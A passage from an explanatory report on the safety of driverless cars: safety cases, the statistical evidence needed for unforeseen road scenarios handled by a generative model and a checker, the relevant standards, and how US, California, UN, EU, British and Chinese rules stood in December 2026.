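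The problem also occurs outside power cuts. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. In July, NHTSA told robotaxi companies that it had found a pattern of interference with first responders and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Remote staff have also created extra work for police by asking officers to check on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. According to Maxwell, Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

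San Francisco already sends companies messages telling them to avoid an emergency scene. Its fire and emergency departments want these messages to go directly into Waymo's software, so that cars stay away without waiting for staff to act. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to this. Automatic messages would not help with a car that is already at the scene. Firefighters need a way to take control of that car even if nobody answers the phone, with safeguards against thieves.

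## What must a safety case show, and what does the law require?

Novelty monitors, driving models, safety checkers and remote staff all fail sometimes, so the maker of a driverless car has to show that together they are safe enough. Makers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the car relies on a generative model in unforeseen scenarios, the hardest part is collecting enough real examples of such scenarios to support the claimed error rates. Regulators increasingly ask for safety cases, but some rules are stricter than others, and some are not yet in force.

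### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that a car stays out of closed freeway lanes, and the evidence might be 2,000 recorded closures that it handled correctly. The argument would be the reasons those closures support the claim, such as that they included night work and every common arrangement of cones, and that the car was running the software now in use.

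A good safety case also records reasons why a claim might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, all 2,000 closures may have had flashing arrow boards, while some crews put out only cones. The developer can then collect more evidence, narrow the claim to closures with arrow boards, or openly accept the remaining risk.

Writing down doubts is useful because the people who prepare a safety case usually want it to succeed. A reviewer who saw the empty veto log from Patronus, for example, should have asked whether any dangerous request had ever reached the veto.

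### A sketch for an on-board generative model

Suppose the main claim is that unforeseen scenarios lead the car to cause serious harm less than once every 10 million miles. Five narrower claims could support it.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car consults the model whenever it needs the model's judgement | Audits of randomly chosen driving, to find surprises that raised no alarm | The auditors may miss them too |
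| The model's advice is dangerously wrong in at most 1 surprise in 100 | Trials on recorded surprises that were not used in training | The recordings may leave out the hardest cases |
| The checker stops 90% of dangerous advice | Dangerous plans inserted on purpose, and real errors from the fleet | The checker may misread the same scenes as the model |
| If the advice is late or the checker rejects it, the car reaches a safe stop | Tests with the model delayed or switched off, including near railway crossings | There may be no safe place within reach |
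| A software change cannot weaken the other claims unnoticed | Repeated trials and a gradual release | A new version may fail in new ways |

The developer can make the safety case easier by limiting what the model may do. If the model's advice can only make the car slow down, keep back or wait, a wrong answer will usually just cause a needless delay. The developer then mainly has to show that those delays are safe and do not block ambulances. But a model limited to these actions would not get a car past a wreck or away from rising water. If the model can also send the car across a solid line or onto the shoulder, the developer needs much stronger evidence about the model's errors.

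### How many surprises are enough?

Suppose surprises that need judgement come once every 10,000 miles. To keep serious harm below one case per 10 million miles, the share of surprises that end in harm can be at most:

10,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 1,000

By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 representative surprises without serious harm, which means driving about 30 million miles. If one surprise ends in serious harm, the number needed rises to about 4,700. Waymo's fleet drives 30 million miles in less than eight weeks. A start-up with 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need about four years.

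A checker can reduce the number of trials. Let e be the share of surprises in which the model's advice is dangerously wrong, and c the share of those errors that the checker stops. If every error that gets through causes serious harm, then:

share of surprises ending in harm = e × (1 − c)

With c = 0.9, the model can be dangerously wrong in at most 1 in 100 surprises, and about 300 trials without such an error are enough to show that it meets this limit. Developers can run those trials on recordings, without putting anyone at risk.

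This works only if the checker's failures are independent of the model's. A checker might stop 90% of the bad plans that engineers insert but only 50% of the model's real mistakes, because the checker and the model misread the same traffic cones. The model would then have to be wrong in no more than 1 surprise in 500, and the number of trials needed to show this would rise to about 1,500.

The developer also needs evidence for the 90% figure. To support it at 95% confidence, the checker would have to stop 29 dangerous plans in a row. If the model produces one dangerous plan per 100 surprises, collecting 29 would take about 2,900 surprises, nearly as many as the 3,000 needed without a checker. Deliberately inserting dangerous plans is much quicker, but the developer then has to argue that they resemble the model's own mistakes. Combining two results that each have 95% confidence also guarantees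 only 90% confidence that both hold.

Surprises that the monitor misses count against the same limit. If it misses 10% of surprises and 1 in 100 of those ends in serious harm, the missed surprises reach the limit of 1 in 1,000 even if the model never makes a mistake.

The trials must also be representative. A developer could quickly collect 3,000 surprises by driving past the same roadworks every day, but those trials would reveal little about how the vehicle handles floods or police officers.

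The limit of one case per 10 million miles is a choice. It is about half the rate of serious-injury crashes among human drivers in Waymo's comparison, but about nine times the rate for Waymo's own cars. If surprises alone had to cause no more harm than Waymo's cars now cause in total, the developer would need about 27,000 surprises without serious harm.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents guide developers on what to put in such a case. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

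| Document | Edition | On unknown scenarios | On machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Account for hazards nobody has found, and keep looking for them after release | Argue that the training data and tests are adequate |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | First, 2022 | Search for unknown hazards and show that the remaining risk meets criteria set in advance | Short advisory guidance |
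| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Look for inputs that the data cover poorly | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and monitor both in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Address them in the design and testing of a whole Level 3 or 4 system | Treat learned components as part of that system |

UL 4600 is the only one of the four built entirely around the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that a developer must address or justify excluding, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle, so it is fairly easy to apply to a new kind of model. The result depends heavily on how critical the independent assessor is.

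The methods behind these documents are less suited to a model that generates a new response each time. SOTIF analysis depends on a specification. Engineers can specify what a car should do at a stop sign, but not the right response to a scene nobody has described. For such scenes, they can specify limits instead, such as never entering a coned-off lane unless a worker directs the car into it.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to define what their training data should cover and to check the data. A carmaker that buys a web-trained model may not know what is in its training data, so it may be unable to show that a test scene was new to the model. For example, a model trained after the police traffic break may handle that scene well because it learned from the online video and comments, but still fail in the next strange situation.

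A generative model's errors are also harder to count. A classifier that chooses between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" is right or wrong, but two differently worded descriptions of a road closure may both be acceptable. People or another model must judge the descriptions, and those judgements contain errors too. Restricting the model to a fixed list of actions solves this problem but rules out any response not on the list.

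### Retraining, repeatability and monitoring

Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, because retraining can remove an old ability while adding a new one. Developers therefore need to test every new version on recordings of unexpected scenarios that they never use for training. They also need to replace these recordings from time to time. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes the same scenarios, its score will no longer show how well it handles new ones.

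A gradual release limits the harm from a fault that these trials miss. Suppose a company first installs an update on 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The updated cars will drive 200,000 miles a week, so a fault that occurs once every million miles will take an average of five weeks to appear. Gradual release is good at catching common faults, but a rare one will usually reach the whole fleet.

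Engineers also need to be able to reproduce a mistake. For that they need the exact sensor data, the software version and the time at which the model's answer arrived, as well as a fixed random seed. If a replay ignores timing, a correct answer that arrived 0.3 seconds too late will look fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless systems, requires the car to record emergency manoeuvres, collisions, requests to remote staff and stops in a minimal risk condition, along with the software version. These records would help investigators after a crash, but a car that drives between two cones without stopping or requesting help may trigger none of them. It would log crossing a lane line, but it has to keep that entry only if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. A developer who uses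 a model to handle unforeseen scenarios should therefore also store the model's inputs and advice, including those from uneventful drives.

UL 4600 links monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may be false. For example, suppose the fleet meets 400 surprises a week and the developer claims that the model's advice is dangerous in at most 1 in 100. The model should then average no more than four dangerous answers a week. If the claim were true, ten or more in one week would happen less than 1% of the time, so the company should restrict the model's use while it investigates.

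A model that kept learning while it drove would undermine all of this, because each car would soon have a slightly different model. The EU rules allow continuous learning if the manufacturer documents how the system processes the data. For rare situations, it seems much safer to freeze the model and retrain it centrally.

### The law in December 2026

| Place | Main rules | Status | Approval needed first? |
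|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Recalls and crash reporting | In force, with no performance standard specific to ADSs | No |
| California | Regulations of April 2026 | Adopted, with some parts phased in | Yes |
| United Nations | Regulation 185 and a non-binding template | Regulation not yet in force | Yes, in countries that apply the regulation |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426, amended in March 2026 | In force | Yes |
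| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | Yes, under the full scheme |
| China | National standards and permits | In force for cybersecurity, updates and data recording | Yes |

### United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal agency has to approve a driverless system before it is used. NHTSA acts mainly after that point. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The school-bus and closed-lane recalls show that this process can lead to quick repairs, but also that some faults are discovered on public roads.

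*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that NHTSA said in July 2026 it was speeding up work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective. A rule requiring a convincing argument about unforeseen scenarios may not meet that condition, although a rule requiring cars to stop within a certain distance easily does.

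California requires permits to test and deploy autonomous vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the DMV completed its new regulations on April 28, 2026, and that the state's Public Utilities Commission still has separate rules for robotaxi services. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and applicants must submit a structured safety case (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

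The mileage requirement provides little evidence about rare situations. At one surprise per 10,000 miles, a light vehicle would meet about five in 50,000 miles. Even if it handled all five without harm, that record would be consistent with a car that causes harm in 45% of surprises. The safety case therefore has to supply nearly all the evidence about unforeseen scenarios.

The DMV can also restrict a permit without withdrawing it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. This is useful in rare situations because it keeps the cars away from one hazard while letting them drive where their record is good.

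### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted common rules for ADSs, in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, which also recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to use it.

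The binding version of the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles, which will become Regulation 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier expected date for the rules, about a month after the article was published.

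The rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. They rely on these more than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley notes that the draft had no numerical performance requirements, so approval authorities will have considerable discretion. A guidance document should make their decisions more consistent, but it is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

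Even a broad rule needs definitions, and these can be hard to settle for unusual scenes. At a meeting in May, experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so developers would have to consider animals either way.

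### The European Union and the AI Act

The EU's approval rules for driverless systems, introduced in 2022, combine a safety case with some fixed tests. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The manufacturer must also generate scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations".

This wording leaves out scenarios that nobody could reasonably foresee, and manufacturers may also overlook combinations. The rules require an ADS to respond to wheelchair users, and their example scenarios include an animal moving into the lane. A manufacturer could test both thoroughly but never test them together, for example with a wheelchair user chasing a duck.

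The rules suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. To show this from driving data alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive that many hours.

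That fleet size is realistic because the EU allows only 1,500 registrations a year of each driverless vehicle type. In May 2025, the European Commission (2025) planned to lift the limit by 2026 for all the uses the rules cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit first for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h, but not for robotaxis.

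People often assume that the EU's AI Act adds strict duties for driving models. *How Could Generative AI Support Compliance with the EU AI Act?* (Keser, Shoeb and Knoll, 2024) treats AI for driving as high-risk under the Act, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* (2026) lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties begin in August 2028.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties do not apply directly to cars. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by one part of its first annex, which includes vehicle type-approval law. The Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight apply to driverless cars only when the EU writes them into its vehicle rules. For now, a developer's main task in the EU is to satisfy the vehicle approval authority.

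### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company will be legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Regulators will be able to fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Most of this depends on further regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

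Since January 2026, China has required new vehicle types to meet standards for cybersecurity, software updates and the recording of automated-driving data. Its 2024 general technical standard for ADSs is voluntary, but in 2025 officials were preparing a mandatory ADS safety standard. Inside Global Tech said in May 2026 that China might adopt the UN template domestically. Robotaxi companies also need permits from local authorities. The data-recording rules could help officials investigate events such as the mass stoppage in Wuhan, but they do not require companies to publish the results.

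### Better on average, or safe in every known situation?

These laws don't settle how safe a driverless car must be. One view is that it should be allowed if it causes less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. The other is that it must also avoid unreasonable risk in each situation people can identify.

The argument for judging autonomous vehicles by their average safety is that delaying them also harms people. If regulators had kept Waymo's whole fleet off the road until it could handle every construction zone, and people had driven those miles instead, there might have been about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

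The main objection is that an average can hide a new danger to particular people. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year, mostly to adults in cars, but injures two children by passing stopped school buses. There are 98 fewer injuries overall, but the children and their parents did not agree to that exchange. The company could avoid injuring the children and still prevent the other injuries by fixing the fault or keeping its cars away from school routes at certain hours. Tsipursky therefore argues that federal tests should cover exceptional situations, including what the car does when its confidence drops and what a remote helper may authorise.

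EU law requires the manufacturer to show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in "each of the safety relevant scenarios". The safety principles under Britain's Act must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

The EU rules and ISO's safety standards define "unreasonable" risk differently. The EU rules compare the vehicle with a manually driven one, while ISO's standards refer to what society considers unacceptable. A car that is slightly better than people at avoiding children near school buses might pass the EU's test but fail ISO's, if society expects a machine to stop every time. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a shared understanding of such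 terms to know what to expect from one another.

A regulator can judge safety separately in only so many driving situations. If it divided driving into 1,000 situations and demanded statistical proof for each, even 271 million miles would leave many of them with almost no data. In some situations, autonomous vehicles would also appear to perform worse than human drivers just by chance.

The comparison with a competent and careful driver is useful because people can apply it to a single event. They can tell without crash statistics that a careful driver would not overtake a patrol car that is holding back traffic. But the standard can be too lenient where a car has abilities that people lack, such as lidar that works in the dark, and it doesn't settle cases where careful drivers would disagree.

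A reasonable compromise is to apply the two standards to different risks. Once a hazard is known, as freeway closures were after April 2026, the operator should have to show that its cars handle that hazard safely or keep them away from it, regardless of their average safety record. For hazards nobody has identified, the only possible requirements are a low overall rate of harm, a serious search for new hazards, and a quick response when one appears.
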